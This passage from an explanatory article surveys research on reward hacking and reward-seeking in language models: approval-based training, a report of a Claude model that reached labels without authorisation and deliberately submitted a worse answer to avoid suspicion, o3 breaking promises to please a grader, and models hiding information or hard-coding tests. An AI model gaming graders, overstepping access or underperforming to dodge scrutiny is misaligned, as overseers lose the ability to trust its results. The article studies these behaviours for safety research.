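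The verifier in the loan task made no mistakes, so it would have scored perfectly on the odds-ratio test. A stronger penalty might not have helped either. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model trained in the ordinary way still hid the information in its tone.

In the last setting, an agent on a small grid had to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to cover the camera and then collected the reward twice, which short-sighted agents didn't do. But when the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well.

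These results show that the mechanism works where the designers built in a multi-step hack. The two language model experiments had only two steps each, and the programming model was initially told to write bad code so that it would have room to improve.

### Approval is a proxy too

The approval is itself a learned or human judgement, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a policy can exploit it. They prove that their method removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but the incentive to influence the approval of the current step remains. A step that merely persuades the overseer is rewarded as much as one that helps. The method also can't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that returns the expected output for each known test. The researchers argue that these hacks are usually easier to detect, provided each step is small enough for the overseer to judge.

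A more accurate overseer isn't always safer. In one thought experiment, traders in a prediction market forecast how well each loan summary will turn out. They might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and approve the hack.

Approval must also be independent of outcomes, and in many process reward models it is not. In the loan task, the researchers tried approving each summary according to how well a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision from it. The hack returned because the trained model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen one. Math-Shepherd similarly judges each step by having another model finish the solution from there, and Farquhar and colleagues rule it out. Human judgements of each step, like those Lightman and colleagues collected, are closer to what Farquhar's team wants.

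Giving up outcome feedback also has a drawback, because a policy trained by approval won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise in advance. For example, experts took one move by the Go program AlphaGo for a blunder and later called it brilliant. For mathematics with a fixed answer key that the policy can't alter, this drawback seems large and the protection limited. The case for approval seems stronger when an agent writes its own tests, edits the files that its grader reads, or does something that can't be detected from the result alone.

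In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using their method on the models of the time, which they thought too weak to do serious harm before someone noticed. That reason is less convincing now that Anthropic has described a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct labels, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

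### Models that aim at the grader

That example comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't reveal this while the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a reward-seeking model will then act the same way as a model whose behaviour depends only on the task.

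To separate the two, the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They used documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

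| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion (%) | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The run trained o3's capabilities and included no safety training. In 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also followed the grader's supposed preferences about code style more closely, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training.

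Rewarding wrong work that a verifier accepts may teach a model something more general than a particular trick. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests was much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. Its average shift towards them was 86 percentage points, up from 33.

The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to show what caused the effect in o3. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare verified rewards with learned ones, and their definition of a grader covers both, so their results aren't evidence for preferring either one.

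*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to try to predict when such habits spread. The equation relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. With reward in place of reproductive success, a trait becomes more common if the responses that show it earn more than average, even if the reward never measures it. In a simulation with GRPO, a trait that correlated with good actions became more common and one with a negative correlation became less common, as the equation predicts, while a trait that no response showed couldn't spread.

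Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training is one such pressure and makes reward-seeking more likely. A model that works out what the grader checks can earn reward in every environment, whereas returning the expected output for one known test suite earns reward only on that suite. In the toy model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments were varied enough.

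If this is right, fixing one verifier at a time will remove individual tricks, but the general strategy of optimizing for reward will still have an advantage. Training on many more tasks may not help either, because a model that competently optimizes for reward scores as well as one that optimizes for doing the task itself.

Meinke (2026) describes a limit of better verifiers in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model sees that it could make its code pass by hard-coding the test results, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and writes a proper solution. The verifier works as intended and the success rate rises, but the model behaves well only because it expects to be caught if it cheats.
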